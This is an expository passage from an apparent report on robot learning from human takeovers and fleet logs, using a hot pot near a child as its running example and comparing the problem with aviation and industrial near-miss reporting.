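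Nothing in these tasks could hurt anyone, and the participants stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or too slow. The study therefore can't show how people react to danger, but it suggests that people often take over because the robot is slow. That could be harmful in the kitchen, where an impatient operator may take over when the robot stops with the pot to let the child pass. RLIF, which penalises the last action before a takeover, would then penalise the robot for waiting.

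Drivers also take over for ordinary reasons. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using driver-assistance systems on public roads. About 60% coincided with a turn, a lane change, or a stop, such as at a red light. Among users of such systems surveyed in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% said they switch the system off when they don't trust it, and 68% said they do so when driving is fun.

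The corrections also vary in quality. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. But the researchers measured quality only by the number of steps left to the goal. By that standard, steering the pot on a long detour around the child would be a poor correction.

### What a takeover depends on besides danger

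Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a formula for when people step in:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_H) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\pi}}[Q(s,a)] - c\big).$$

$Q$ is the value of an action, $a_H$ is what the human would do, and $\hat{\pi}$ is what the human expects the robot to do. The constant $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. People are more likely to step in when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because a mistake with the glass jar would be worse.

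Under this formula, the same danger can produce different labels. If the human's action is better by 2 units, the chance of a takeover is 84% when $c$ is 1 and 16% when $c$ is 3. An operator with a hand on the controls might resemble the first case, and one who is busy with three other robots might resemble the second. The label also depends on what the operator expects the robot to do. An operator who wrongly expects it to swerve will wait too long, and one who wrongly expects it to keep going will take over unnecessarily.

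Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people supervising a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The supervisors took control 30% to 40% of the time, and the model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers. But it uses only the current moment, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people predict the robot accurately.

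Even when we know why people step in, their corrections may not be good enough to copy. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, addresses this for humanoid robots, which are hard to steer. Its developers divide each recording into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator hesitates or pulls back the hand, and the recovery. As in RECAP, they train a value network to pick out the actions worth repeating. They put a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage so that the fumbling doesn't count as part of a good recovery.

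Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Copying every correction, as HG-DAgger does, gave worse results than training on the original demonstrations alone. The position of the penalty also seemed to matter. Moving it to the start of the takeover cut success at erasing from 65% to 50% with other settings unchanged, though with 20 trials that is a difference of only three successes.

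The adaptation stage of a takeover is itself hazardous when the robot is handling a pot of hot water. The robot pauses while the operator, wearing a headset, copies its pose, and the developers cut this pause from the recording. A child nearby would keep moving during the pause, but the training data would omit that movement.

To address this problem, Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as hints. Their algorithm gives the human's actions a bonus during training but stops that bonus from spreading to the moments before the takeover. Otherwise, the policy would learn that getting into trouble is good because help follows. On three real tasks, the algorithm raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points over other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort.

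None of these methods identifies which takeovers were about danger. The best remedy is to have operators mark the reason for each takeover, as suggested earlier, and have someone else review the recordings. At two minutes per clip and $40 an hour, reviewing all of Wang and Zhou's takeovers would cost about $22,000. Reviewers also make mistakes. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels agreed 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Those reviewers were labelling visible things like turns and lane changes, and danger is probably harder to judge.

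### What late takeovers leave out

An operator who takes over late, like a safety driver who brakes just before a crash, shows the robot how to stop in an emergency but not how to avoid one. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of takeovers with high, average and low delay, which gave termination scores of 6.69, 4.33 and 2.14 respectively (lower is better). The takeovers came from an artificial expert because the humanoid is too difficult for people to control.

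Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that operators tolerate a certain amount of accumulated error. They take over at time $t$ when the total cost of the last $w$ steps exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha.$$

A distracted operator has a high threshold for taking over. People can't state their threshold as a number, but they usually know afterwards how late they took over, so the method asks them to choose one of four grades.

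| Grade | Definition in the driving tests | Equivalent with the pot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or drift | The robot's path around the child is a little too tight |
| 2 | A crash will follow within 10 steps, or the car slows a lot or misses a clear opportunity | The robot is heading for the child |
| 3 | The run will end unless someone acts immediately | The pot is about to reach the child |
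| 4 | The crash has happened, or the expert can't prevent it | The water is already falling |

The method then compares pairs of recorded segments. A segment that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, but only if the operator was at least as tolerant during the first. For example, a takeover at grade 3 shows that a lot of error had built up, whereas a segment that an attentive operator let pass can't have contained much. A segment that a distracted operator let pass proves little. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total learned costs of the two segments, training fits them to the comparisons using

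$$P(i \text{ is costlier than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}.$$

With enough comparisons, the network should learn to assign high costs to the actions that tend to precede takeovers, without anyone labelling them. Zhu and colleagues also add random errors to the expert's actions and train the network to assign higher costs to bigger errors. Without this step, nearly every highway run ended early. Finally, the policy learns to copy the expert and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

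The tests of LfDI used human experts and a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. The table shows the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Test | LfDI | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

On the highway, cars trained with LfDI also travelled almost twice as far as those trained with HG-DAgger, though slightly more slowly. Cars trained with Expert Intervention Learning, which assumes prompt takeovers, learned to drive fast and crashed every time. LfDI's gains were much smaller outside the highway test, perhaps because that test used the most takeovers, over 2,200. The results also depended on the quality of the grades. When the researchers replaced the experts' own grades with those they had asked the experts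 to aim for, 58% of highway runs ended early.

Grading 2,200 takeovers at ten seconds each takes only about six hours, but it doesn't fully make up for late takeovers. On the humanoid's high-delay data, LfDI scored 3.99, about as good as HG-DAgger with average delay but much worse than HG-DAgger's 2.14 with low delay. The grades also mix slowness with danger, since a slight slowdown counts as grade 1. In a real kitchen, every grade 4 example would be an accident.

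### How quickly people react

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews how long drivers take to respond when a car asks them to take over. In 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Across published studies, many of them in driving simulators, means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. A minority of drivers take far longer than average.

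At half a metre per second, a robot carrying a pot travels 57 centimetres in 1.14 seconds and 1.4 metres in 2.72 seconds. These drivers were sitting at the controls and had a warning, whereas a remote operator may have to notice the danger without one, over a video link that adds delay. The closest figure for robots comes from Sirius, which discards the actions before each takeover to allow for a reaction time of about two seconds.

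Danger can also keep growing after the takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was still closing on the one ahead when assistance switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. An algorithm that marks only the moments before a takeover as dangerous could therefore miss the most dangerous moment, and might even teach the policy to copy it.

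### Letting the robot ask for help

A robot that asks for help early gives the operator more time. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the internal signals that a VLA's vision-language model passes to its action generator. It records the usual pattern of these signals during successful demonstrations, and the robot requests a takeover when the current signals differ from this pattern by more than a threshold.

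The threshold then adjusts automatically. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the threshold falls. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, the request came too early, so the threshold rises.

In a simulated drawer task, the researchers varied when the expert took over but trained on the same number of expert actions each time. Success after training was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. Early takeovers use the expert's time on things the robot can already do, and late ones miss part of what it needs to learn. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. Software played the expert in all of these simulations. On a real cable-insertion task, TimelyDAgger also did better than copying human demonstrations or waiting for a human to step in.

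The best moment for learning may not be the safest one, though. TimelyDAgger raises its threshold when an early request taught it nothing new, but an early request may still be worthwhile when hot water is involved. Its signal also measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, a weakness it shares with HG-DAgger's danger threshold. Liang and colleagues propose that cars allow the predicted takeover time plus a buffer, and a robot could do the same. This would mean more requests, and the researchers warn that people may treat very early ones as false alarms.

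### Why most takeovers may be false alarms

Even prompt takeovers by people who care only about danger can be poor labels, because danger is rare. Imagine that 1 moment in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that harm would follow if the robot carried on. The operator takes over in 95% of dangerous moments and 2% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 moments, 100 are dangerous and lead to 95 takeovers, while the 99,900 harmless ones lead to 1,998. The share of takeovers that mark real danger is

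$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%.$$

| Dangerous moments | Takeover rate when dangerous | Takeover rate when harmless | Takeovers that mark danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.2% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

Fortune (2016) reported that test drivers in Google's early self-driving cars had taken over 69 times for safety reasons, and that when Google replayed these events in simulation, it found the driver had prevented contact with another object in 13 of them (19%). According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, Google deliberately encouraged handovers so that its engineers could learn from them. The blog post *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* adds that companies typically tell safety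 drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and that what counts as doubt varies between drivers and companies.

The other 56 takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, since they may have been responses to hazards that happened not to lead to harm. *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, quotes Google as saying that the car's behaviour in them could cause contact in other settings. Similarly, the operator is right to object if the robot swings the pot over the spot where the child was sitting a minute earlier.

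False alarms also do less damage if training includes the moments without a takeover. In the example, a network that learns how often people step in would find a rate of 95% in dangerous situations and 2% in harmless ones, a difference large enough to tell them apart easily. Methods that train only on takeovers can't make this comparison. The comparison helps only if the false alarms are scattered at random. If operators take over whenever a child is within two metres, whatever is in the pot, the network will learn that rule and the robot will be overcautious.

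Telling operators to be less cautious would improve the labels, but it would put the child at greater risk. It is better to let them take over freely and sort the takeovers later.

### Estimating what would have happened

Takeovers are hard to sort because each one prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done. If the operator stops the robot a metre from a child, nobody can know whether it would have stopped by itself. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell from their recordings what would have happened if assistance had stayed on.

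Waymo estimates the missing outcome by simulating the few seconds after each takeover as if the driver had not stepped in. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company checks the simulation for collisions and near misses, then adds the event to a library for testing later software. It warns that future versions of its models may give different results. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the replay must accurately model, among other things, how other people would have reacted and how the car brakes.

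A kitchen replay would need the same things, plus the water. The takeover would look unnecessary if the simulated child stood still, but like a rescue if the child ran forward. Developers could run each replay a hundred times, varying the child's movements, and label the takeover with the share of runs that end in a scald. Zhang and colleagues report a cost of $0.80 per simulated episode, so this would cost $80 per takeover. With about 22 takeovers for every dangerous one, finding each real danger would cost about $1,760, not counting the cost of modelling the child.

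Replay also makes errors. If it correctly flags 90% of the dangerous takeovers in the example and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, about 30% of the flagged takeovers will be dangerous. That is much better than 4.5%, but most of the flags are still wrong. Also, if the simulated children never run, replay will label as harmless every takeover in which an operator correctly saw that a child was about to run.

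Staged trials with a mannequin and cold water can check the replay. The operator signals when they would take over but leaves the robot in control, so everyone can see what it does next. By the earlier estimate, each example costs about $27. These trials check the replay's braking and spilling, but not the child's movements.

### When operators start to trust the robot

Takeovers become harder to trust as judgements of danger as the policy improves. Zhu and colleagues expect operators to step in later when the policy is better, because they trust it to recover from small mistakes. They saw delays even though they hadn't asked the experts to delay. Sometimes the experts didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would correct itself and then took over too late to prevent a crash.

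The last row of the table above shows what growing trust might do. The robot is safer, so danger is rarer, and the operator steps in less often. There are fewer false alarms per hour, but the operator now misses 40% of the dangerous moments, and the log records each of them as a moment that a human let pass. An algorithm that treats the absence of a takeover as approval will learn to treat these moments as safe.

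The operator of a good robot also gets very little practice, and few people could stay alert through the long waits between dangerous events. If a child steps into a robot's path once per 100,000 robot-hours, someone who watches four robots for 2,000 hours a year will see this about once every 12.5 years.

If the robot requests help when it needs it, the operator doesn't have to watch all the time, but will know less about the situation when taking over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look back at the road and switch modes. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, among drivers who had been reading, younger ones took 3.6 seconds on average to take over and older ones took 4.3. The robot would carry the pot about two metres in that time.

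A better remedy is to stage dangerous moments at unpredictable times, with a mannequin and cold water, and record how often and how quickly each operator responds. This gives operators practice and measures their miss rate, which developers need to decide how far to trust that moments without a takeover were safe. Twenty trials a month would cost about $540 per operator at the price given earlier. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, however, because an operator who misses one danger in ten would still catch all twenty about 12% of the time.

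## What can a policy learn from a deployed fleet's logs?

Once home robots are common, most will work with no operator watching, so most dangerous moments will pass without anyone taking over. The robots can still record those moments, but turning the recordings into a safer policy takes several steps, and any of them can lose or mislabel the most important examples.

### From a saved event to a new policy

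A home robot can't easily send its developers everything it records. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, one recording of a robot packing a phone into its box took up 1.58 gigabytes, for a task lasting two to three minutes. At that rate, a home robot working eight hours a day would produce at least 250 gigabytes, and a connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need more than a day to send them. Compressing the images could cut this about tenfold, as Takanami and colleagues found, but nobody could review eight hours of video per robot per day. So a fleet's developers have to choose what to save, and a typical pipeline would work like this:

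1. **Trigger.** The robot continually overwrites its last minute or so of sensor data. When something trips a trigger, such as a hard stop, an unexpected force or a person coming very close, it saves the data from before and after the event, much as Tesla's cars do.
2. **Upload.** The robot stores the recording on board and sends it later, retrying if the connection fails. Takanami and colleagues avoid live streaming because wireless links drop frames.
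3. **Labelling.** People or models judge what happened and whether the recording is fit for training.
4. **Retrieval.** Developers search older logs for similar situations.
5. **Retraining.** They fix the list of recordings, so that they can later trace what the policy learned from, and update the policy.
6. **Redeployment.** They test the new policy, then release it, hold it back or return to the old one.

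Recordings are easy to mislabel. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents software for managing this cycle and tests it on 500 recordings, 194 of which experts had rejected for training. A vision-language model that only watched the videos accepted 16% of the rejected recordings. The full system, which also examined the final moments closely and kept notes made during the run, accepted 2.1%, or four recordings. However, the experts were judging usefulness for training, and danger may be harder to spot.

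### Mistakes that nobody staged

Logs are worth this trouble because people who stage failures have to guess how a robot will fail. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made unsafe examples in a simulated kitchen, partly by altering good demonstrations so that the gripper opened too early or the arm hit an obstacle. They also let a trained policy attempt six tasks and labelled its accidents. Opening the gripper too early accounted for 38% of the unsafe training examples but only 6% of the policy's accidents. Its most common problem was an unstable grasp, at 41%.

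The difference affected what a model could learn. Training on the staged examples raised one vision-language model's score for detecting unsafe episodes from 60 to 75 on new staged examples, but only from 51 to 55 on the policy's own. (The score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe episodes detected with the share of alarms that are correct.)

A fleet also meets more situations than any one robot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the successes, failures and takeovers from 16 two-armed robots to train one policy for eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%.

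### Collective Experience Learning

*Learning from Fleet Experience* goes further and removes human corrections from this stage of training. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, starts with a VLA that has already learned from demonstrations and takeovers. The robots then work by themselves, and operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure. AFIL, described earlier, steers a policy away from failed movements, whereas this method uses each failure to search for successes worth practising:

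1. The system takes up to three seconds of a failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. This skips the final frames, which may show only what happened after the mistake.
2. It converts each frame into a list of numbers describing the camera images and the robot's joint positions.
3. It compares this clip with every successful attempt in a shared store and finds the stretch of each that matches best. The matching allows for differences in speed.
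4. It keeps the ten closest stretches and adds a second of recording on either side.
5. It raises the chance that training will use the actions in those stretches. The policy then learns by ordinary imitation and returns to the robots.

Each short chunk of successful actions $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which determines its probability $P(i)$ of being chosen for training:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + m_i, \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

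Here $m_i$ is the share of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch. Chunks start with a weight of 0.5. After one failure, a chunk fully inside a retrieved stretch has a weight of 1.44 and one entirely outside has 0.44, so training uses the matching chunk about three times as often. If several robots spilled water while turning past a chair, the system would find trips in which other robots made a similar turn without failing, and training would use those turns more often.

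The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. The table shows the results for packing a phone, a task with ten steps.

| Robots contributing data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Small fleets made the policy worse, possibly because they had too few successes to match the failures. The search itself was important. With 16 robots but no search, the success rate was 64.2%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the table can't separate the two effects.

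People still did a lot of work. The 96 robots, all at one site, completed 9,834 attempts in one day, and operators had to label the outcomes, reset the scenes and watch for danger.

### Why task success is the wrong label

The method trains the policy toward whatever the operators label as success. In the phone-packing tests, a robot failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds. If operators applied that rule in the kitchen, a robot that waited 20 seconds for the child to move away would count as a failure. The system would then search for trips in which robots in a similar position kept going, and train the policy to copy them.

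As with AFIL, the policy would also learn to imitate unsafe successes. In SafeCasa's policy runs, 41 of 399 successes were unsafe, while 79 of 121 failures were safe. If a fleet had similar rates, about a tenth of the successes its policy imitated would be unsafe.

Developers could change both labels, using dangerous moments as the search queries and storing only attempts that were both safe and successful. Requiring success would exclude runs in which the robot was safe only because it did nothing. When *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested policies without further training, between half and four-fifths of their apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never engaged with any of the task's objects.

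### Contact, braking and distance as danger labels

A fleet may make thousands of attempts a day, so developers will want software to label the dangerous actions. Contact is the most direct signal, but it can come too late and lead the software to label the wrong action. *WAtcher* (2026) tested a monitor that uses predicted camera images to catch dangerous movements. The monitor cut trials with a hazardous contact from 52 to 14, but trials in which an object lost its support only from 56 to 25. In 12 of the 39 trials that remained hazardous, the danger came from an earlier movement that the monitor had accepted. If a robot leaves a pot half over the edge of the counter and it falls a minute later, labeling only the moment of the fall would miss the mistake.

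Hard braking is easy to detect, but the threshold is difficult to choose. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) applied a permissive threshold to recordings of highway traffic and found 492 events, of which 63.4% were mild and only 4.9% were hard braking. A system can also fail to brake when it should. In simulations from *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), an emergency-braking system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a car ahead. But all 75 were slow approaches to a stopped car, in which the danger measures stayed below their thresholds until contact. Home robots also move slowly, so the same weakness could matter more in a kitchen.

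Distance to people is the other common basis for labelling frames as unsafe. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, labelled 34,912 frames from three sets of recordings of mobile robots. In one set, HuRoN, a frame counted as unsafe if the robot touched something or a pedestrian was closer than 0.6 metres. It counted as potentially unsafe if a pedestrian was between 0.6 and 1.2 metres away or a proximity sensor was active. The other sets used somewhat different distances. Across all three, 4.06% of frames were labelled unsafe.

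Applied to the kitchen, the HuRoN thresholds would often give the wrong answer:

| What happens | Label | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops with the pot and lets the child walk past, half a metre away | Unsafe | Less than if it had kept moving |
| The robot carries cold water past the child at half a metre | Unsafe | Mostly a wet floor |
| The child, 1.5 metres away, starts running at the robot | Safe | A collision in just over half a second |
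| The robot leaves the hot pot at the edge of the counter and drives off | Safe | The child may pull it down |

The third case is especially difficult because the "potentially unsafe" label can begin too late for a gentle stop, which takes one second. If the child runs at two metres per second and the robot moves at half a metre per second, the label begins only 0.48 seconds before they collide.

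Time-based measures can help detect near misses with moving people. Time to collision, introduced earlier for cars, would flag the running child. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) also describes post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If the child ran through a doorway half a second after the robot had left it, this measure would record a near miss even if both had kept moving normally. Neither measure accounts for what is in the pot.

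Farooq and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mainly cover distance and contact. They also tested whether vision-language models could recognise the labelled situations. The best model classified 73.4% of frames correctly, but labelling every frame safe would have scored 71.6%, and no model identified more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. One version warned before 84 of 86 unsafe events, but only 18 warnings came at a useful time, while 51 were too early and 15 too late. These were small open models with no training for the task, so the strongest current models may do much better.

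A better label for the pot would combine distance and speed with the water's temperature and how full the pot is. The robot could measure the temperature with an infrared sensor and save the reading with the video.

### Hazards that trigger nothing

A robot that saves data only when it detects contact, braking or a nearby person may save nothing about a pot at the edge of a counter. If developers treat the hours without these triggers as safe, the policy will learn that leaving the pot there is fine.

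One remedy is to upload random clips as well. Suppose reviewers watch 3,000 one-minute clips, which costs $4,000 at the reviewing rate assumed earlier, and find no hazard of this kind. By the rule of 3, the hazard could still appear as often as once in 1,000 clips, or about once every 17 robot-hours. Random review can therefore find common careless habits, but it would almost certainly miss a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 hours. Developers depend on families to notice and report such rare hazards, as pilots report near misses.

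### Whose homes are in the logs?

A fleet's logs cover the homes of people who bought a robot, left it switched on and agreed to share its data. Parents of toddlers may be less likely to do all three. Suppose 2% of the fleet's homes have a toddler, but 10% of later customers' homes do. Hazards that arise only around toddlers will then be about five times as common among the later customers as in the logs.

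Importance weighting can correct the estimated rate, but the policy would still have learned about toddlers from only 20 families. Recruiting more families with toddlers would help more than adding thousands of ordinary homes.

The logs also change whenever the policy does. If an update makes the robot stop two metres from every child, close approaches will mostly disappear from new recordings. In Collective Experience Learning, each training process keeps only the latest 350,000 frames of successful work, a little over three hours. Examples of passing a child safely could soon drop out of such a store, and the policy might forget how to do it, much as the Pong program forgot to avoid the forbidden zone. Children's behaviour may change too, for instance if they learn that they can stop the robot by running at it.

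A fall in the number of triggers after an update is hard to interpret, because the robot may have become safer or it may have stopped noticing children and so stopped braking for them. Developers can guard against this by keeping a permanent set of dangerous events for training and testing. They can also run the old and new policies side by side in similar homes, with triggers that don't depend on the policy's own reactions.

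### Removing one person's corrections

Developers sometimes need to undo part of what a fleet has learned, because someone withdraws consent or has taught a robot something harmful. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studied this with a simulated delivery task and a simulated arm. Three scripted users took turns correcting a policy, which trained after each session. The researchers then reran the whole sequence without one user to see what the policy would have been without that user's corrections.

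When users corrected the robot by taking over, deleting one person's data and retraining on the rest in a single pass gave the wrong policy. Repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order gave the right one, apart from random variation between training runs. The order mattered because the latest sessions have the most influence on the final policy.

Nudges were harder to remove. A nudge blends the robot's own action with the user's preferred one:

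$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{user}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, 70% of the recorded correction is what the robot was already going to do. For example, if a visitor has taught the robot to cut close behind the child's chair and a parent later nudges it slightly further out, the recorded correction is still mostly the visitor's route. None of the methods recovered the right policy for nudges of this strength.

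Continuing to train without the harmful user wasn't enough either. In the delivery task, one of that user's habits initially appeared in 66 percentage points more trips than it should have. After eight more rounds of training by users who all opposed it, the excess was still 10 points, because the old corrections remained in the stored data. Deleting those corrections reduced the excess to 1 point. The policies were small and the users perfectly consistent, so removing a habit from a real VLA may be harder. Developers would also have to repeat every update since that person's first correction, which would be expensive.

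Removing a family's logs can also make the robot less safe. If only 20 families with toddlers share their logs, each family that leaves takes away about 5% of the evidence on how toddlers behave around the robot. Developers could recreate the near misses in simulation before deleting the recordings, but the family may also want the simulated child deleted if it moves exactly as theirs did.

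## Can aviation and industrial near-miss reporting serve as a model for robot fleets?

Aviation has collected near-miss reports for fifty years, and similar reports could reveal hazards that a robot's triggers miss. Aviation's reporting system began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the other airline told its own pilots about the near miss but had no system for telling pilots elsewhere.

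The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the body that enforces the rules. A report goes through four steps:

1. Someone involved in an incident describes it to NASA. Most reporters are pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or dispatchers.
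2. A safety analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and keeps the details of the incident.
3. Analysts add codes that make the report searchable, and the most useful reports go into a public database.
4. If the report points to a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible. NASA has no power to order a fix.

The protection from punishment is limited. The FAA can't use a report to discipline the person who filed it, as GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026) notes. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put it on the pilot's record. It waives the fine or suspension only if the violation was unintentional and the pilot filed a report within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years.

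NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which airline and air-taxi pilots filed 53% and mechanics 3%. It issued 36 alerts that month. Over fifty years it has issued about 8,150, or one for every 280 reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies the reports, so each one, like a takeover, records one person's judgement of danger.

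### Reports and recordings

Many airlines also download data from their aircraft after ordinary flights and use software to search it for events such as a steep descent or a hard landing, much as a robot fleet's triggers would. This flight-data monitoring catches mistakes that the crew didn't notice or would rather not mention, but it doesn't show why they happened. On the approach to Dulles, it would have shown two aircraft descending too early, but the crew's account was needed to show that the wording of the clearance was confusing.

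Airlines also run their own reporting programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to a committee that usually includes the company, the FAA and a union. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports from members about 1,458 events in 2025. Reports fell during the year, and the foundation's possible explanations include better training, the season, and employees simply reporting less (AIN, 2025). The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes that the reports show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

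A robot fleet needs both incident reports from people and logs from the robots. If a parent reports finding a pot of hot water at the edge of the counter, the log can show when the robot left it there and what its cameras recorded. Without the report, nobody would know which minute of the log to look at.

### Do minor events predict serious ones?

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich claimed, based on an insurance company's records, that for every serious injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury. ISHN's *The safety triangle* describes how this became one of the best-known ideas in industrial safety. Many safety managers took it to mean that serious and minor accidents have the same causes, so preventing minor accidents would also prevent serious ones. If that were true for robots, developers could prevent serious injuries, such as scalds, by training robots on data from hundreds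 of harmless bumps.

Minor events are more common than serious ones, but the rest of the claim is weak. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, and the ratio varies between companies and between kinds of accident. Manuele (2017) calls it a myth that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries equally. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, distinguishes between using the triangle to describe accidents and using it to predict them, and the prediction fails. In The Safety Mag, Krause gives the example of one worker who falls off a railcar and another who bumps into someone in a hallway, and both end up with the same bruise. Only the fall could easily have killed someone, and preventing hallway collisions won't prevent falls.

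A weaker version of Heinrich's idea has better support. The study discussed in ISHN's article covered more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. The link got weaker as the incidents got less severe, and its shape depended on how the researchers defined severity. Minor incidents may therefore help identify a badly run mine without showing what will cause a death there.

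For training, what matters is how many serious events begin the same way as the minor ones. If an update prevents a share $r$ of minor events, and a share $f$ of serious events have the same cause, then

$$\text{fall in serious events} \approx f \times r.$$

Suppose an update prevents 80% of a robot's bumps against furniture, but only 10% of scalds begin with such a bump. Scalds would fall by about 8%. They could even increase if the robot avoids the furniture by carrying a hot pot through the middle of the room, where a child plays.

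Cold-water spills are useful for teaching a robot to avoid spilling hot water, because both slop over the rim for almost exactly the same reasons. Developers can therefore train on frequent minor events, but they have to check for each mechanism that the minor and serious events share a cause. They should also weight each event by the harm it could easily have caused. An empty-handed robot brushing a chair would get little weight, while a hot pot left at the edge of a counter would get a lot, even if nothing happened.

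### Why workplaces hear about so few accidents

Factory and construction employers often ask workers to report near misses internally, but official records usually cover only incidents that injured someone. US employers must report a work-related death to the government within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24. Britain also requires reports of certain "dangerous occurrences" in which nobody was hurt, such as the collapse of a crane.

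Workplace records were a poor source on robot accidents even when robots worked only in factories. Larry Layne (2023) had to search US records by keyword to count robot-related deaths, and found 41 between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. If a robot scalded a child in a family kitchen, the injury wouldn't appear in workplace records, because the child isn't an employee.

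Companies leave many injuries out of their official logs. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared these logs with medical records for 38 contractors at a construction site. Companies with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, and those with a good one had left out 47%. Near misses are even easier to leave out, since they produce no medical record.

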